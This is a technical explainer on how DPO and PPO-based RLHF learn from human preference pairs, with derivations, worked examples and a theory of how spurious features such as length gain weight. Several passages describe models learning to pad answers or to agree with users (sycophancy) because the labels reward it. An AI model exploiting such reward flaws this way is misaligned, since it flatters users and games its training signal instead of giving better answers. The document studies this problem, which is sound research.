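# Offline contrastive preference learning and PPO: what each method learns from preference data, and which spurious correlations it picks up

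## Preference data, learned rewards and the two training methods

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. This teaches it to continue documents, but not yet to answer questions well, so developers add later stages of training. One of these stages, preference tuning, uses human judgments because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers use those choices to adjust the model.

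There are two main ways to train a language model on people's comparisons of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second network to predict people's choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from that network. The classic algorithm for the second step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Contrastive preference learning trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a second network. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

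With either method, the model learns from people's choices, which are an imperfect guide to quality. People often pick the longer answer or the one that agrees with them, so a model can learn to write longer answers or agree with the user instead of giving better answers. The two methods may pick up these habits to different degrees and in different ways.

### Policies and preference pairs

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy π is the language model being trained, and an action is a whole response. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives this probability as a product with one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is the token's probability given the prompt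 and the tokens before it. The product is tiny for long responses, so the methods work with logarithms, which turn it into a sum.

The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Developers have usually already fine-tuned it on example answers, so it can hold a conversation.

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator has labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. One response is "Canberra." The other is "The capital city of Australia is Canberra. So, to answer your question, the Australian capital is Canberra." Both are correct, and the second adds nothing useful. The annotator picks the longer one, perhaps because it seems to show more effort. The dataset then records the long answer as chosen and the short one as rejected, but it doesn't record why the annotator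 chose it or that the choice was close.

Most real pairs are less clear-cut. The introduction to the RLHF Book, a textbook on this kind of training, gives two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single plain sentence, and the other is a long page of headings and bullet points. The long answer also contains more advice, so someone who prefers it may be responding to the advice or to the layout, and the label is the same in both cases.

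The annotator can also be a language model, whose labels reflect its own biases. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies the book, most DPO training now uses labels from a strong language model.

### From comparisons to a reward

Both methods need a rule that connects choices to quality, and both normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a numerical score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

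P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these predictions, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

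To learn rewards from data, developers train a network to make the recorded choices probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the standard loss for one pair as

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss is 0.69 when the margin is zero, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. It keeps falling as the margin increases, but more and more slowly. If a hundred annotators had seen the Canberra pair and split evenly, the best-fitting margin would be zero. If they had split 73 to 27, it would be about 1. With a single label, no finite margin minimizes the loss, so training on this pair alone would push the long answer's score up without limit. Only the other pairs in the dataset limit the increase.

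The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists other ways in which real preferences depart from the model. They drift while people are labelling, depend on framing, and combine several qualities that the model compresses into a single score. They can also be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce their choices.

### The shared objective

Once there is a reward, the obvious next step is to make the policy give responses that earn a lot of it. Doing only that tends to end badly, because the learned reward is reliable only for text resembling the text behind it. Both methods therefore aim at a compromise:

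maximise: expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is taken over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. For each prompt, it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one gives the optimiser more freedom to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy may converge on a few high-scoring answers.

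For the Canberra pair, suppose the reference policy gives the short and long answers equally often, and the learned reward puts the long answer 1 point ahead. A policy that always gives the long answer gains half a point of expected reward, and its divergence from the reference policy is log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty is β times that divergence, so it exceeds the gain at β = 1 but is only about 0.07 at β = 0.1, well below the gain.

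This sum does not depend on why the long answer scored higher. The penalty is the same for a move towards padding as for an equally large move towards accuracy, so it can limit the damage from a mistaken reward but does not help distinguish a mistaken reward from a sound one.

### The two routes

RLHF reaches the objective in four steps.

1. Developers sample pairs of responses, typically from the reference policy, and annotators label them.
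2. Developers fit an explicit reward model with the loss above. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score.
3. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the penalty for divergence.
4. PPO makes the responses that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable, with a limit on how much each update can change. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, often for thousands of batches.

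OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT made this recipe standard. According to Lambert, its developers used about 10,000 examples for the initial fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* counts four networks that PPO keeps in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network, which estimates the expected reward so that PPO can tell which outputs do better than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common successor to PPO, removes the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so the update favours the first response, disfavours the last and leaves the middle two alone. GRPO also divides each score's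 difference from the average by the spread of the scores. The RLHF Book now describes GRPO as the go-to algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. Since GRPO still samples from the current policy and optimises against a reward, much of what holds for PPO also holds for GRPO.

The contrastive route has two steps: collect the pairs, then train the policy on them. A contrastive loss is one that compares examples with each other instead of judging each alone. DPO's loss is the reward-model loss with one substitution. In place of the output of a separate network it uses the implicit reward, a quantity computed from the policy itself:

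implicit reward = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues derive this reward by solving the shared objective for its optimal policy and rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of that policy. Training then widens the margin between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses, without sampling or reinforcement learning.

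If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the long Canberra answer and halves that of the short one, their implicit rewards become about +0.07 and −0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that margin of 0.14 gives a 53% preference for the long answer. For a 73% preference, the odds of the long answer against the short one would have to grow by a factor of e^10, or roughly 22,000. With a small β, a modest preference in the data can therefore cause a very large shift in what the policy generates, as in the shared objective.

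### Fixed data and fresh responses

The two methods also differ in where their training text comes from. Standard DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a dataset collected beforehand. PPO is on-policy, meaning it trains on responses sampled from the current policy, though these become slightly stale because PPO usually makes a few updates on each batch before sampling again.

RLHF also generally depends on a fixed preference dataset, quite possibly the same one DPO would use, because its reward model is trained on it. The reward model scores new responses during RLHF, but those scores are still based on the human judgments in the original pairs. If the reward model learned from those pairs to score longer responses higher, the policy can raise its reward by making its new responses longer.

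The gap between the fixed data and the policy varies. In the original design, the pairs come from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would rather reuse public datasets. For cases where the model that produced the data is unavailable, they proposed first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses to narrow the gap. In more recent practice, the gap can be wider. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, both responses came from other models, the chosen ones from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

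The loss and the data source are separate choices, although the standard methods fix both. Online DPO keeps the contrastive loss but applies it to pairs sampled from the current policy and labeled by a reward model or another judge. Ordinary DPO and PPO differ in both loss and data source, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

### Causal and spurious features

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) divides a response's features into causal features, which determine its real quality, and spurious features, which correlate with the preference labels in the training data without determining quality. The spurious correlations may fail once the model is in use. Length is the standard example of a spurious feature. Other examples are formatting, as when annotators favour numbered lists whatever the lists contain, and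 agreement with the user, which turns into sycophancy when a model learns to rely on it.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, by the same team, gives a cleaner example in which a model must recommend one of two hotels. The better hotel is determined by price, star rating, amenities and distance from the convention centre. Street number and lobby size are irrelevant, but the researchers built the training data so that both correlated almost perfectly with quality. A model could do well in training by relying on street numbers, but it would then go wrong wherever the correlation didn't hold.

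To make the division precise, Moya and colleagues assume invariance, meaning that human preferences stay the same when a response's spurious features change and its causal features are held fixed. This is not literally true of the annotator who chose the long Canberra answer. Moya and colleagues partly concede this, since they call a feature spurious because it *should not* govern the model's behaviour, and allow that it may well sway annotators. The assumption is best treated as an idealisation. It is useful because it separates two ways in which length can come to predict preferences. Annotators may reward length for its own sake, in which case some labels are wrong. Or longer answers may be better on average, in which case length predicts the winner even if every label is right. Better annotators would fix only the first problem.

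The division also depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a thorough explanation wants content that takes up space, so a very short reply would fail them. Padding a short reply to the same word count would not help either.

The Canberra pair is a tie, this literature's term for two responses of equal quality that differ in spurious features. A trained model's preference between them cannot come from quality, so ties are useful for testing whether the model relies on spurious features.

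### The dispute over DPO and PPO

In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a simpler way to reach the same goal. They reported that it matched or beat PPO-based training at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert says a fierce debate followed. Critics published comparisons in which PPO still did better, though Lambert describes DPO as only "a hair behind" in them. Researchers have since studied what causes the gap. One possible cause is PPO's use of fresh responses. Another is that the contrastive loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

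## Checking when the two methods should give the same policy

The DPO loss follows from the shared objective under several assumptions. If those hold, DPO and RLHF reach exactly the same policy.

### From the shared objective to the DPO loss

For a given reward r, one policy maximises the shared objective of expected reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref):

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

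This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so high-reward responses gain. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To show that no other policy does better, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy π as

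β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

In the Canberra example, the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, and the reward is 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one. At β = 1, the products are 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 for the long answer and 0.5 for the short one, so Z is about 1.86 and the optimal policy gives the long answer 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives the long answer 99.995% of the time.

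Z is easy to compute with two possible answers. For a language model the sum runs over every text it could write, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even an estimate is expensive. RLHF therefore uses PPO to approach the optimum by trial and error. DPO instead solves the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second still contains Z, but it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore removes it:

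r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) = β log(π\*(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π\*(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x))

In the Canberra example at β = 1, the implicit rewards of the long and short answers are 0.38 and −0.62. Both are lower than the original rewards by log Z, which is 0.62, so the difference between them is still 1.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. The last step is to put it into the reward-model loss and replace the unknown π\* with the policy in training, π. The result is the DPO loss for one pair:

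−log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution still allows any preferences that a reward model could express. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. In each set of reward functions that differ only by such shifts, exactly one has the form β log(π / π_ref).

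A shorter notation helps with what follows. Call log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x) the policy's log-ratio for a pair. It is positive when the policy gives the chosen response more often than the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

−log σ(β × (policy's log-ratio − reference log-ratio))

and the optimal policy satisfies

optimal log-ratio = reference log-ratio + reward difference / β

### What the agreement depends on

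Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods can agree even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, which the usual statement of the result assumes. The DPO loss of a policy equals the reward-model loss of the reward for which that policy is optimal, and every policy is optimal for some reward. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is therefore the one that RLHF would reach from the best-fitting reward, however badly that reward fits. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, and the dataset compares the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so both methods return the reference policy. Agreement requires only that a finite best-fitting reward exists, though the shared policy may be wrong if the Bradley–Terry assumption fails.

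The policy network must also be able to represent the optimal policy, and the reward network must be able to represent the best-fitting reward. Limited capacity can prevent either. The comparisons must cover all the responses the policy might give, since each comparison constrains only the relative probability of its two responses.

Finally, both methods must train to the optimum, and in practice they stop well short of it. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters using DPO and tracked the pairs in which the reference policy gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Training had corrected the ranking in fewer than 10% of these pairs when the held-out loss reached its lowest point.

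They also used the formula for the optimal log-ratio to estimate what share of pairs a perfectly trained policy would rank correctly. For four open chat models, the median estimates ranged from 93% to 99%, while the models' actual accuracy was 40% to 42%. The four included models trained with RLHF and models trained with DPO, so incomplete optimisation occurs with both methods.

When all the assumptions hold, the two methods also pick up the same spurious correlations. If the labels favour long answers, the best-fitting reward does too, and both methods learn the same policy, with the same bias towards length. If the methods differ in the spurious features they pick up, at least one assumption must have failed.

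### When the reference policy favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation relies on a further, unstated assumption. According to their main theorem, the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the chosen response the higher probability in every training pair. By the formula above, the reference log-ratio must therefore exceed −(reward difference / β). They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives if the reference policy favours the rejected response more strongly than this bound allows.

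A single pair is enough to test the condition. Let the reward difference be 1, β be 0.5 and the reference log-ratio be −3, so that the reference policy gives the worse response about 20 times as often as the better one. The RLHF optimum has a log-ratio of −3 + 1/0.5 = −1 and still gives the worse response about 2.7 times as often, so the condition fails.

To find DPO's optimum, suppose that many annotators label the pair and 73% of them choose the better response, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1. If m is the margin, β × (log-ratio + 3), the average loss is

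−0.73 log σ(m) − 0.27 log σ(−m)

The slope of the loss is σ(m) − 0.73, which is zero when m = 1. The log-ratio is then 1/0.5 − 3 = −1, the same as for RLHF. The table shows the loss at several log-ratios, alongside the loss when the dataset holds a single label favouring the better response.

| Policy's log-ratio | Margin | Average loss with labels split 73 to 27 | Loss with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
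| −3 (reference policy) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −1 (RLHF optimum) | 1 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.605 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.094 | 0.018 |

When the labels for a pair are split, the DPO loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum and rises if the policy moves past it to rank the pair correctly. If the pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the policy favors the preferred response more strongly, so DPO has no finite optimum.

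The two halves of the theorem's proof use different labels. Yang and colleagues use Bradley–Terry preference probabilities to show that the methods agree when the condition holds, but the argument works equally well when the condition fails. For the claim that the methods then disagree, they shift the RLHF optimum slightly towards the chosen response and find that the DPO loss falls, which is true only if every label on the pair favours that response. With such labels, the same shift would lower the loss whatever the reference log-ratio, including when the condition holds. In an appendix, they acknowledge that DPO's algebra is valid whatever the sign of the optimal log-ratio, and they place DPO's optimum at infinity, which again assumes a single fixed label.

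The second half also gives the two methods different information. DPO learns from one label, while RLHF uses the true reward difference of 1. Fitting a reward model to the same label would push its reward difference towards infinity, and the RLHF optimum would shift accordingly. The methods differ in the proof because of this difference in information, so the theorem does not show that a poor reference policy separates DPO from RLHF.

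The objective that both methods share has a weakness. A policy can optimise it perfectly and still favour the response people like less, because the penalty keeps the policy close to a bad reference policy. Yang and colleagues make the same point about RLHF, but they consider it a legitimate trade-off in that case. A falling DPO loss is therefore poor evidence that the rankings are correct. In the example, the average loss drops from 0.693 to its minimum of 0.582 while the ranking stays wrong.

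Such pairs seem to be common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs failed their condition. The reward difference divided by β averaged 0.20, while the reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47. Much of that spread may come from length, because every extra token lowers the probability of a whole response. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the extra tokens have a typical probability of 0.4, they contribute about −46 to the log-ratio. Chosen responses are usually longer, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a negative log-ratio can result from length even when the reference policy does not favor worse content.

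Yang and colleagues also tested DPO with deliberately bad reference policies, which they made by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 15% to 17%. Their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), scored 24% to 28%. CPO adds a margin to the DPO loss to push the policy towards ranking each pair as labelled. The result suggests that a bad reference policy hurts DPO, but they did not test an RLHF model, so it is unclear whether RLHF would have done better. CPO would also push harder towards the long Canberra answer, since it enforces the label whatever the reason for it. Yang and colleagues warn that CPO may amplify biases in the data.

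### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Chen and colleagues report that most preference datasets have one label per pair, either because they use a single rater or because they release only the combined verdict. They also warn against confusing a single label with a unanimous preference. The loss is the same in both cases, but an infinite log-ratio is the correct optimum when everyone prefers one response, whereas one person's preference is little evidence of how strong the general preference is.

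Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had made this their main objection to DPO. A 100% preference requires an infinite reward difference, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability for any value of β, and the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference. Small samples make this worse. If 80% of people prefer a response, about half of all groups of three annotators will choose it unanimously, and their data will show a 100% preference.

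They demonstrated the problem on small artificial tasks. In one, the policy chose among 1,000 equally good responses, and the dataset held 1,000 random comparisons, each decided by a coin toss. The correct policy was the uniform reference policy. DPO instead fit the noise, concentrating on a few responses that happened to have won and lowering the probability of some losers to about e^−57. Raising β did little to prevent this.

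Their remedy was identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a response beats another one drawn at random. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, this amounts to putting a different reward into the usual RLHF objective. The new reward can never leave the range from 0 to 1, so even a unanimous preference produces a finite difference. Developers can again train on pairs directly, now with a squared loss:

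(policy's log-ratio − reference log-ratio − 1/(2β))²

The IPO loss rises again once the log-ratio has moved more than 1/(2β) from the reference, while the DPO loss for a single label keeps falling. If one of two responses always wins and the reference policy is uniform, IPO gives the winner 73% of the probability at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it 100% at either β.

But IPO does not lead to the same policy as standard RLHF. In the worked example, where the RLHF optimum was −1, IPO's optimum is −2 with one label and about −2.5 with labels split 73 to 27. IPO's optimum also depends on which responses the dataset compares, since a response's chance of winning depends on its opponents. For this reason, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study the effect of sampling separately from that of the reference policy. The bound applies only to the ratio between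 the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the probability of each can still move far from its reference value.

The original IPO experiments did not involve language models, and later results are less favourable to IPO. When Yang and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.4%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts, IPO scored 26.9% and DPO 28.9%, with overlapping margins of error. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that preventing infinite margins is not enough to make a better model, and real training runs stop long before margins become infinite anyway.

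### Whether a separate reward model has the same problem

In theory, PPO's reward model also overfits to pairs that are rarely compared, because it is trained with the same loss as offline contrastive methods. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, which gives a good estimate of the difference in their rewards. It compares the first with the third only once, so the estimated difference is infinite, and there is a 27% chance that the third response wins that comparison. If it does, a policy trained on the estimated rewards would choose the third response.

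In practice a separate reward model may still help. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that developers regularise reward models, which keeps the rewards from reaching the infinite values needed to fit the labels exactly. The policy then trains on finite rewards, so the penalty still constrains it. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although developers can still stop its training early. This is a plausible explanation of why RLHF might be more robust, but they did not test it, because their experiments compared only DPO and IPO.

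Developers can also soften the labels. Zhu and colleagues gradually replace the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions during training, so that the model learns from frequent comparisons and largely ignores rare ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly unreliable, for reward models that overfit strong preferences. If the loss treats every label as 95% certain, the margin that minimizes it for a single pair is 2.9 instead of infinity. The calculation is the same for DPO, so smoothing would limit its margins too.

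*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) combines the two approaches by fitting an explicit reward model, then training the policy offline so that the policy's implicit rewards match the model's scores. This gives each preference pair a finite target and requires no reinforcement learning. The method was more robust than DPO to variations in preference data quality, and brought modest gains even when the data were unbiased.

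## Inspecting preference data for spurious features

DPO and the reward model in RLHF usually learn from the same preference pairs, so a developer can look for spurious features in those pairs before choosing a method. However, it is hard to know which patterns matter. Length can predict the labels without the trained model learning to reward it, and a model can learn to favour or avoid long answers even when chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average.

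A theory that Moya and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 explains both cases. It covers a policy simple enough to solve by hand, and its predictions depend only on a few averages over the preference data.

### How a spurious feature gains weight

The simplified policy is log-linear. It describes each response y to a prompt x by a fixed list of numerical features, φ(x, y), such as the number of correct facts and the number of words. The probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where θ holds one weight per feature and θ · φ(x, y) is the weighted sum of the features. Training can change only the weights.

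If the reference policy has the same form, the margin for a preference pair is β × (θ · Δφ), where Δφ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, and θ is the change in the weights since training began. Minimising the DPO loss is then logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features.

Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of Δφ, with a force of β × (1 − σ(margin)). For small margins, 1 − σ(margin) is close to 1/2 − margin/4. The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. Averaged over all pairs, the push is

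(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ

Training settles where this push is zero, which gives the equilibrium that Moya and colleagues derive:

Σθ = (2/β)μ

- θ is the change in the feature weights from the reference policy.
- β is the penalty weight, as before.
- μ is the average of Δφ over all pairs. Its entry for length is positive if chosen responses are longer on average.
- Σ is a matrix of average products. Each diagonal entry is the average squared difference in one feature. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the differences in two features, and it is positive if the response with more of one feature usually has more of the other.

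A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. Its mean can differ between chosen and rejected responses, such as when chosen responses are longer on average, and this difference appears in μ. It can also correlate with a causal feature, and this correlation appears in the off-diagonal entries of Σ.

As an example, take two features, content and length, with β = 1 and Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The equilibrium is a pair of equations:

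2 × θ_content + θ_length = 2 × μ_content

θ_content + 2 × θ_length = 2 × μ_length

Solving them for the length weight gives

θ_length = (4/3) × μ_length − (2/3) × μ_content

The first term comes from the mean difference in length and the second from the correlation. The two terms have opposite signs, so they can offset each other.

| Average lead of chosen responses, μ (content, length) | Learned weights, θ (content, length) |
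|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.10) | (0.093, 0.053) |
| (0.12, 0.06) | (0.12, 0) |
| (0.12, 0) | (0.16, −0.08) |
| (0.12, 0.12) | (0.08, 0.08) |

In the first row, the policy puts more than half as much weight on length as on content. In the second, chosen responses are still longer on average, but the channels' effects cancel, so the policy puts no weight on length.

In the third row, chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average, and the policy learns to favour short answers. Responses with better content are usually longer in this data, so choosing for content alone would have made the chosen responses longer. The equal lengths are best explained by choices that also favoured shorter responses.

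A feature's weight also depends on its units. Counting length in characters instead of words makes the weight smaller without changing any decision. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring the average square of the spurious features' contribution to the margin, before multiplying by β. For the first row this is 0.053² × 2, or about 0.006. Its square root, 0.075, is the typical size of length's contribution, compared with 0.13 for content.

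### When the two channels cancel

The cancellation in the second row looks like a coincidence, but one familiar kind of label always produces it.

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge by content alone. Their reward for a response is w · φ, with w = (0.12, 0). Let d be the difference in features between the first and second responses of a pair. An annotator picks the first response with probability σ(w · d). The difference between chosen and rejected is then d, and otherwise it is −d, so its average for this pair is d × (2σ(w · d) − 1). When w · d is small, that is about d × (w · d)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

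μ = ½Σw

For w = (0.12, 0), this is (0.12, 0.06), the second row of the table. Substituting μ = ½Σw into the equilibrium gives θ = w/β for any invertible Σ. The policy recovers the annotators' weights, scaled by 1/β, and puts no weight on length.

Chosen responses are longer in this data only because better content tends to come in longer responses, and the correlation term removes exactly this effect. Even with large margins, the DPO loss over unlimited data is lowest at θ = w/β, because logistic regression has the same form as the process that produced the labels.

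The main theorem in Moya and colleagues is that if either channel is present, the spurious weights at equilibrium are "generically" nonzero. The exceptions, according to a footnote, form a set of measure zero, so exact cancellation would almost never occur if someone picked μ and Σ at random.

But if annotators ignore spurious features, as the paper's invariance assumption requires, and follow the Bradley–Terry model, μ always equals ½Σw and the channels always cancel. The word "generically" therefore excludes this textbook case. The theorem is correct, and Moya and colleagues point out that it does not need Bradley–Terry annotators. However, a spurious feature can keep its weight at the optimum only if the labels depart from the textbook case in some way.

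The appendix to the paper describes several sources of labels, which differ in how they depart from it.

| Experiment | How the labels arise | Why spurious features gain weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no annotator | The researchers draw Δφ directly, with a mean and covariance of their choice | Nothing links μ to Σ, so cancellation would be a coincidence |
| Linear, biased annotator | Bradley–Terry choices based on causal and spurious features | The annotator rewards the spurious features |
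| Linear, unbiased annotator | Bradley–Terry choices based on causal features alone | Training adds weight early and removes it later |
| Neural network | Choices based on a hidden quality score | Spurious features carry extra information about quality |
| Hotels | The hotel with the higher computed utility always wins | Spurious and causal features almost never disagree |

With the unbiased annotator, the spurious weights overshot the predicted level and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had become too large for the small-margin approximation.

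In the second row of the worked example, the length weight rises and falls in the same way, with small margins throughout. At the start, the push is proportional to μ, so length gains weight half as fast as content. If training follows the average push in very small steps, the length weight peaks at about 0.023, when the content weight has reached 0.074, and then falls back to zero. Since real training runs stop well short of the optimum, a model can keep some bias towards length even when further training on the same labels would have removed it.

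The hidden quality score is probably closer to real preference data. Suppose annotators judge true quality, and the content and length features each equal true quality plus independent noise of the same size. With suitable units, Σ is again [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and chosen responses lead equally on both features, as in the last row of the table. The two features then get equal weight, even though annotators judged only quality, because length still helps to predict quality once the content score is known. This suggests that a model will rely more on spurious features where it is worse at recognising quality directly.

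One other linear simulation does not fit this account. According to its listed settings, the labels depend only on causal features, and the spurious features change sign at test time. A model trained on tens of thousands of such pairs should give the spurious features almost no weight. Yet accuracy on the reversed test levelled off just below 50% as the training set grew to 50,000 pairs. Presumably the labels are also linked to the spurious features in some way that the settings do not list.

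### Tests on a neural network and a language model

More data from the same source does not remove a spurious weight that is present at the optimum. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall in a new setting into two parts. One is estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The other is the gap between the best model for the training data and the best model for the new setting, and collecting more pairs from the same source does not change that gap.

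They tested this on a small neural network, where the linear theory does not apply exactly. Each example had ten causal features, ten spurious ones and an additional spurious "shortcut", all derived from the hidden quality score. A second network with fixed random weights mixed these features together, so the trained network did not receive them as separate inputs.

In the adversarial test, the researchers reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality. Accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the network was following the spurious features when they conflicted with the causal ones. Its accuracy was about 70 points higher when the two kinds of features agreed.

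The experiment's settings made this outcome likely. The shortcut had a noise level of 0.15, against 1.0 for the causal features, so it tracked quality much more closely. Training a network only to predict the labels therefore favored using the shortcut. The experiment supports the claim that extra data doesn't help, but it provides little evidence about how strongly models rely on spurious features when trained on ordinary preference data.

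For the hotel task described earlier, the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta. The training set had 5,000 pairs, with a correlation of 0.99 between the irrelevant attributes and true quality. They then tested the model on 2,000 pairs in each of three conditions.

| Correlation between irrelevant attributes and quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kept | 92% |
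| Removed | 74% |
| Reversed | 64% |

Every training label was correct, so the drop from 92% to 64% cannot come from annotator bias. The model had still learned something about price, location and star ratings, because a model that used only the irrelevant attributes would have been wrong about nearly every pair in the reversed test. Causal features therefore had more influence here than in the neural network, despite the near-perfect correlation.

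These experiments use synthetic data because the researchers needed to know which features were causal. They say the next step is to test on natural preference data.

### How far the theory applies to a reward model

Most of the theory applies unchanged to reward models. Training a linear reward model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to DPO with β = 1 and reference weights of zero, so its equilibrium is Σθ = 2μ. Given the same features and pairs, the reward model relies on spurious features in the same proportions as DPO. Real reward models and policies may represent text differently, so this equality holds only within the simplified setting.

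Moya and colleagues also ran a small reward-model experiment in which spurious weight arose for another reason. They used five items, with Bradley–Terry labels based on causal features alone. In one comparison, a causal feature and the spurious feature both differed by exactly 1, and no other comparison involved either feature. The data could therefore determine only the sum of their weights, which was 0.1. Gradient descent starting from zero would give each feature a weight of 0.05.

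In this case Σ has no inverse, so the cancellation argument does not apply. The problem is coverage, so repeating the same comparisons would not help. The dataset would need a comparison in which one of the two features differs without the other.

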